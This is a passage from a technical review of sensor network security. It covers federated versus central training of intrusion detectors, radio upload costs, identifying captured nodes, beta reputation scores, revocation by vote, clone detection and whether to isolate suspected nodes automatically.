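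Anwar (2025), in *Federated learning with LSTM for intrusion detection in IoT-based wireless sensor networks*, uses the sensors themselves as the participants. Each trains a three-layer recurrent network, and a server combines the results by plain averaging. The tests cover WSN-DS and two datasets from ordinary networks, with different numbers of simulated nodes, but none includes a malicious participant. Anwar argues that a compromised node would have little effect because many nodes share the training. That does not follow when the server uses a plain average, as the update of −20 shows.

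There are other reasons to treat the results with some caution. Anwar reports an accuracy of 97.5% on WSN-DS in one table and 97.8% in another, and the two figures for UNSW-NB15 are 95.8% and 91.2%. The federated model is also reported as more accurate than the centrally trained model on WSN-DS, at 97.8% against 94.3%. This is surprising because a central model can learn from all the same records, and other researchers have trained central models on WSN-DS to above 99%.

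Besides the neglect of poisoning, Liu and colleagues list uneven data, communication overhead and a shortage of realistic benchmarks among the open problems of federated intrusion detection.

### What an upload costs

A model with 10,000 parameters of four bytes each takes up 40,000 bytes, or 320,000 bits. At 250 kilobits per second, the data rate of the CC2420 radio, one upload takes at least

320,000 / 250,000 = 1.28 seconds

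This excludes packet headers, acknowledgements, lost packets and relaying. Larger models take proportionally longer:

| Model | Parameters | Minimum time per upload |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' network (76 inputs, 50 hidden units, 11 outputs) | 4,411 | 0.56 seconds |
| Example above | 10,000 | 1.28 seconds |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) with 18 inputs and three layers of 64 units | 87,296 | 11.2 seconds |

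Uploading the example model once, in 400 packets, takes about as much energy as two minutes of a node's normal operation. The shared radio channel is a tighter limit than the battery. If all 100 nodes upload in turn, they occupy the channel for at least 128 seconds, more than twice the length of a 50-second LEACH round. If every upload needs three radio hops, the total is 384 seconds. Five gateways would need only 6.4 seconds, or none of the sensors' airtime if they had a wired connection.

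Federated learning may not reduce traffic. A record with 18 features of two bytes each takes 36 bytes, so one upload is as large as about 1,100 records. Sameera and colleagues trained for 100 rounds on one of their datasets. Over that many rounds, each participant would upload as much data as 111,000 records. A node producing one record every 50 seconds would need 64 days to collect that many. Anwar reports that federated training used 30% to 40% less energy than central training, but such a saving depends on how much raw data the central system would otherwise send.

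Filtering out bad updates doesn't save the energy and airtime used to send them, because the aggregator has to receive an update before it can examine it. AGAT-FL rejected 22% to 28% of updates, which the paper counts as a saving in communication even though participants had already sent them. Storing an update as 8-bit integers would cut the upload time by three quarters, though rounding might slow the training.

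### Training at the base station on vetted data

For a network with one owner, the simpler alternative is to train the detector at the base station. *A Centralized Machine Learning Intrusion Detection System against Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Malekzadeh and Hosseini, 2026) takes this approach to floods of traffic in sensor networks. Central training alone doesn't prevent poisoning, but the base station can inspect every record, which a federated aggregator cannot do.

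The plant's engineers could collect the first training data while they guard the nodes, then stage attacks of known strength, including grayhole attacks that drop only a few packets. An operator with enough trusted data to make WeiDetect work could use much of it to train the model directly. The base station could also limit how many records it accepts from each node, so one node cannot fill a branch of a decision tree with false examples.

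A model trained once on vetted data becomes less accurate as pumps age and radio conditions change. Regular retraining can help, and elShehaby and Matrawy found that it also weakens some evasion attacks. The base station could retrain on new records but install the new model only after testing it on vetted attacks that it never uses for training. Suppose the test set contains 500 weak grayhole attacks, of which the current model catches 400 and the new one 300. The base station would keep the current model, and an engineer would look at the new records. This check could miss a backdoor or a kind of attack that the engineers did not stage.

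The stored records also make the model easier to repair. If an engineer discovers in June that a node was captured in March, the base station can delete that node's records since March and retrain. In federated learning, the node's updates have influenced every later round. The aggregator would have to restore the model from before the capture and retrain without that node, which is possible only if it kept the old model and the honest participants still have their records.

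## How networks decide which node to blame and remove

The base station has to work out which node an attacker has captured before it can delete that node's records or cancel its keys. An alarm alone is rarely enough to identify the node. If a monitor reports that a cluster head is dropping packets, the head may be malicious, the monitor may have sent a false report, or a poor radio link may have kept the monitor from receiving packets that the head did send. After the captured node is identified, the operator has to choose a response and restore any coverage the network loses.

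### What an accusation proves

Zhang, Yu and Ning, in *A Framework for Identifying Compromised Nodes in Sensor Networks*, start from the number of alerts that honest nodes would raise anyway. Suppose a monitor observes 1,000 actions by an honest neighbour, of which 99% are normal. If it wrongly raises an alert for 1% of the normal actions and correctly does so for 90% of the abnormal ones, the expected number of alerts is

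1,000 × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 19

If the monitor raises far more than 19 alerts, the base station concludes that the monitor, the neighbour or both are compromised, and treats them as a suspicious pair. Two monitors also form a suspicious pair if one persistently accuses a node and the other does not. This second rule is less reliable when some honest monitors have poor radio links.

The base station then combines the pairs with an upper limit on how many nodes the attacker could hold. Suppose node 7 forms suspicious pairs with four other nodes, and two separate pairs exist elsewhere. If node 7 were honest, all four of its partners would be compromised, along with at least one node in each separate pair, making at least six compromised nodes in total. If the operator is sure that the attacker holds at most five, node 7 must be compromised. The base station can remove both nodes in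 any pair this reasoning leaves unresolved, so up to half of the nodes it removes at this stage may be honest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on up to 200 simulated temperature sensors. Two sensors within 10 metres of each other counted as accusing each other if their readings differed by more than 1 °C, and the compromised sensors all reported the same false temperature. When the compromised sensors were tightly clustered, a simple majority vote among neighbours found as few as 10% of them. The new method found more than 60%, but nearly half of the sensors it blamed were honest. At those rates, if 30 of the 200 sensors were compromised, the base station would remove about 18 of them and nearly as many honest sensors. When the compromised sensors were spread out, simple voting found about as many as the new method and blamed slightly fewer honest sensors.

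### Choosing a response

With evidence this uncertain, the response should depend on how much harm it would do to an honest node:

| Response | Effect on an attacker | Cost if the node is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor it more closely | None until more evidence arrives | Energy used by its monitors |
| Route traffic around it | It can no longer drop other nodes' packets, but can still send false readings | Other nodes forward more traffic |
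| Revoke its keys | Other nodes reject its messages | The plant loses its readings until an engineer restores it |
| Send an engineer | The engineer may find tampering and can replace the node | Staff time |

### Scoring nodes on their past behaviour

A reputation system collects evidence about each node over time instead of reacting to single alerts. Many systems use a formula from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, which they designed for online trade:

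trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A node with seven good actions and one bad one scores 8/10 = 0.8. The formula estimates the chance that the next action will be good, assuming that every rate of good behaviour was equally likely before any actions were observed. A node with no history therefore scores 0.5, and a single bad action lowers its score only to 0.33.

*Trustworthy Sensor Networks* (Ganeriwal and Srivastava, 2004) proposes that each node score its neighbours in this way and cooperate only with those above a threshold. In the chemical plant, a forwarder that passes on 90 of 100 packets scores 0.89, while a grayhole forwarder that passes on 45 scores 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the neighbours would stop using the grayhole forwarder. A grayhole forwarder that passed on 83 packets would score 0.82 and stay in use, so a reputation system has the same difficulty with cautious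 attackers as any other method that relies on a threshold.

The framework treats faulty and malicious nodes alike because both harm the network. That makes sense for choosing a route but not for repairs, since a node with a weak battery needs a new battery, while a captured node calls for new keys and a search for other nodes the attacker may have reached. A later version ran on a small laboratory network of Mica2 nodes, which is some evidence that real sensor nodes can do the calculations.

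### False accusations and mutual praise

A node learns faster if it also uses other nodes' reports, but compromised nodes can then lie about their neighbours. Jøsang and Ismail give an example from eBay, where three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first.

Discounting gives less weight to reports from nodes with a poor reputation. If the receiving node has seen R good and S bad actions by the reporter, a report of g good and b bad actions adds this many bad actions to the accused node's record:

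2Rb / [(S + 2)(g + b + 2) + 2R]

The same formula gives the number of good actions, with g in place of b in the numerator. Ten accusations count as 4.3 if the reporter has 18 good and 2 bad actions, but only 0.16 if it has 2 good and 18 bad.

Suppose a node has itself seen 18 good and 2 bad actions by an honest neighbour, and 5 good and 15 bad by a malicious one. Three compromised monitors then each report ten bad actions by the honest neighbour, and two each report 20 good actions by the malicious one:

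| Evidence used | Trust in the honest neighbour | Trust in the malicious neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Own observations only | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| All reports at full weight | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Discounted reports, reporters with a good record | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Discounted reports, reporters with a poor record | 0.84 | 0.28 |

If the network counts false reports at full weight, they reverse the ranking of the honest and malicious neighbours. Discounting reports from nodes with a poor record almost cancels the lies when the liars already have one, but it helps much less when they are captured nodes that had behaved well. With a threshold of 0.5, the malicious neighbour would still pass, and a fourth well-regarded accuser would make the honest neighbour fail by lowering its score to 0.49.

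A node can also forward every packet while sending false reports about its neighbours. The network should therefore score the accuracy of a node's reports separately from its forwarding, but it can check a report only when it has independent evidence about the accused node.

### Alternating good and bad behaviour

ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the beta model assumes a node's chance of behaving well never changes. An attacker can exploit this by behaving well until its trust score is high and then misbehaving. For example, a malicious node that has forwarded 200 packets can drop the next 200 before its trust falls below 0.5.

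A forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of old evidence. Before adding each new observation, the system multiplies the existing good and bad counts by λ. With λ = 0.9, the good count of a node that always forwards levels off at 10, giving it a trust of 11/12, or about 0.92. Seven dropped packets in a row then push its trust below 0.5, whereas without forgetting it would take 201.

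However, seven forwarded packets can bring a node's score back above 0.5 even after a long attack. A short burst of interference could also make an honest node look malicious. If an attacker repeatedly forwards two packets and drops the third, its score never falls below about 0.61. A longer memory would make the score steadier but would again let an attacker build up trust before attacking. The base station could keep one score with a short memory and another with a long one, and require a node to do well on both.

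### Removing a node by vote

If honest neighbours agree that a node is malicious, they can remove it without waiting for the base station. In the random pairwise keys scheme, from 2003, exactly two nodes share each key. Each node that shares a key with node A also holds a secret key for voting against A. To vote, it broadcasts this voting key, and the other voters check it against a hash they store, so nobody can forge a vote. Once a node has seen a set number, t, of valid votes against A, it stops communicating with A.

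A captured node holds voting keys for many nodes, including distant ones. To stop an attacker from broadcasting votes against all of them, the scheme stores each key in a disguised form, which the holder can unlock only after connecting directly to the node it can be used to vote against.

The threshold t is harder to get right. Any t colluding voters can expel an honest node, but a malicious node is safe if fewer than t of its voters are honest. Suppose the attacker holds ten of the twenty nodes in a pump hall, and each node has five voters, chosen at random from the other nineteen. If all the honest voters recognise misbehaviour and vote correctly:

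| Votes needed | Chance that attackers can expel a given honest node | Chance that a given malicious node is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 of 5 | 56% | 44% |
| 4 of 5 | 18% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | 2% | 98% |

No threshold works well, because a higher one makes both honest and malicious nodes harder to remove. If removal takes t votes, an attacker can also avoid it by misbehaving in view of only t − 1 voters. The scheme therefore uses voting as a fast first response and revocation by the base station as a backup.

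Later work focused on the voting process. *On the Distributed Revocation of Nodes in Sensor Networks* (2004) presents a scheme that authenticates votes, sets clearer rules for revocation and is more resistant to copied nodes. *On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks* (Chan, Gligor and colleagues, 2005) treats removing compromised keys as a separate problem from distributing keys. Authenticating votes does not prevent a captured node from casting false ones.

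### Finding cloned nodes

An attacker who has copied a node's keys can load them onto other devices, creating clones that share its identity. *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Parno, Perrig and Gligor, 2005) explains why neighbours miss them. If two clones are far enough apart to have no neighbours in common, each clone's neighbours see only one node with that identity. The attacker can spread misbehaviour across the clones so that none of them exceeds a local detection threshold. The clones can also vote out honest nodes. With a threshold of three votes, an attacker who puts clones of three captured nodes in every pump hall might have enough votes to expel any node. The 2003 scheme tries to prevent this by limiting how many connections one identity can make.

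Signed location claims are better evidence than an accusation because every node can check the signatures itself instead of trusting the accuser. Each node signs a statement of its position, and its neighbours pass this claim on. If another node receives claims from the same identity at two distant positions, it can broadcast both as proof.

The simplest method sends all claims to the base station. It catches every clone if the messages arrive, but the nodes closest to the base station have to relay most of them. Parno and colleagues wanted a method that would also work without a base station, for example in a military network whose data soldiers collect by hand.

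In their randomized multicast, neighbours send each claim to w randomly chosen witnesses. With n nodes and one clone, the chance that at least one witness receives both claims is about

1 − e^(−w²/n)

In a network of 10,000 nodes, 100 witnesses per claim give a 63% chance of catching one clone. This works because there are many possible pairs, which is also why two people in a small group often share a birthday. But storing the claims uses about nine tenths of a Mica2's working memory.

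Line-selected multicast needs fewer messages. Every node that relays a claim also stores it, so each claim leaves a line of witnesses across the network. If a line from the original node crosses a line from the clone, the node at the crossing detects the conflict. The costs grow with the number of nodes n as follows:

| Method | Messages in the whole network | Claims stored per ordinary node |
|---|---|---|
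| Reports to the base station | n√n | One per neighbour |
| Broadcast by every node | n² | One per neighbour |
| Randomized multicast | n² | √n |
| Line-selected multicast | n√n | √n |

These are growth rates, not exact counts. If a network grows from 100 to 10,000 nodes, the number of messages rises 10,000-fold under n² but 1,000-fold under n√n.

Parno and colleagues used random geometric lines to estimate that five lines per location would catch a clone 95% of the time. Their simulations of whole networks seem less favourable. The scale on their chart of detection rates ends at 0.5, which suggests that a single run often missed the clone. If each run had a 50% chance of catching the clone, five independent runs would catch it 97% of the time.

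Relaying claims would use little energy in the plant. With five lines of about five hops for each of the 100 nodes, a node would relay 25 claims on average. At 0.3 mJ to receive a claim and 0.3 mJ to send it, a run would use 15 mJ per node, or 15 seconds of normal energy use. Checking the signatures could use far more. Generating a public key took a Mica2 up to 34 seconds, and if checking a signature took as long at 15 mW, 25 checks would use nearly 13 J, or about three and a half hours of normal energy use. Newer chips should be much faster.

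Both distributed methods assume that nodes know their positions, stay roughly where they are and have at least one honest neighbour to pass on their claims. An attacker can break the last assumption by surrounding clones with other compromised nodes. To counter this, Parno and colleagues propose that more distant nodes sometimes ask for a claim directly when they see a lot of traffic from a node but few claims about it.

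The plant probably does not need these methods because its base station already receives data from every cluster. The base station could look for the same identity in two halls during the same round, if the cluster heads report their members honestly.

### Automatic isolation or human confirmation

Automatic isolation can stop an attack within a round, but every false alarm also removes an honest node's coverage. Suppose the plant used the detector with a 0.2% false-positive rate and isolated a node after a single alarm. If false alarms were independent and nobody restored the nodes, half the honest nodes would be isolated after 346 rounds, or less than five hours.

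Requiring three alarms in a block of ten rounds would reduce the plant's losses to about one honest node every two months. The actual rate would probably be higher, since false alarms may keep falling on the same nodes. A grayhole node that the detector catches in 75.6% of rounds would usually reach three alarms in about four rounds, or 200 seconds, but a more cautious attacker may take a very long time.

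The remaining nodes also do more work. If four forwarders share a hall's traffic equally and the network isolates one, the other three each carry a third more. If forwarding accounts for half of each node's 1 mW power use, battery life falls from 312 to about 268 days. An attacker might prefer to trigger such isolations, because the network then shuts down its own honest nodes.

Waiting for a person to inspect the node avoids many of these mistakes but gives the attacker more time. If an engineer takes eight hours to arrive, a malicious forwarder that receives 13 readings per round and drops half of them can drop about 3,700 readings. The inspection may also miss the compromise, because an attacker who obtained the keys by power analysis leaves the node and its software unchanged.

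The plant could combine the two approaches by automating only the steps that are easy to reverse. After repeated alarms, other nodes would route around the suspect node, and the base station would keep its readings but mark them as unverified. An engineer would then decide whether to revoke the node's keys. Proof of a clone could justify faster revocation, because it does not depend on trusting the node that reports it. But revocation would still shut out the genuine sensor along with its clones.

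### Restoring coverage

After a node is removed, its neighbours may be able to take over its forwarding, but they cannot measure the temperature of the pump it monitored, so the operator also has to replace its readings. A spare sensor beside each critical pump would keep the readings available, ideally with different hardware so that one flaw does not expose both sensors.

An engineer who reinstalls a captured node should give it new software, new keys and a new identity, and fix the weakness the attacker used. The node should start with a neutral trust score. Jøsang and Ismail warn that people in online markets can escape a bad reputation by changing their names, so only the operator should be able to issue new identities.

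Experiments on identifying compromised nodes provide little evidence about the effects of isolating them. Zhang and colleagues measured how many compromised nodes their method found and how many honest ones it blamed, while Parno and colleagues measured detection and communication. Neither group measured how long an attack continued after the first alarm, how many hours of honest readings the network lost or how long it took to restore coverage. An operator would need those figures to decide whether isolating a suspected node does less harm than leaving it in place.
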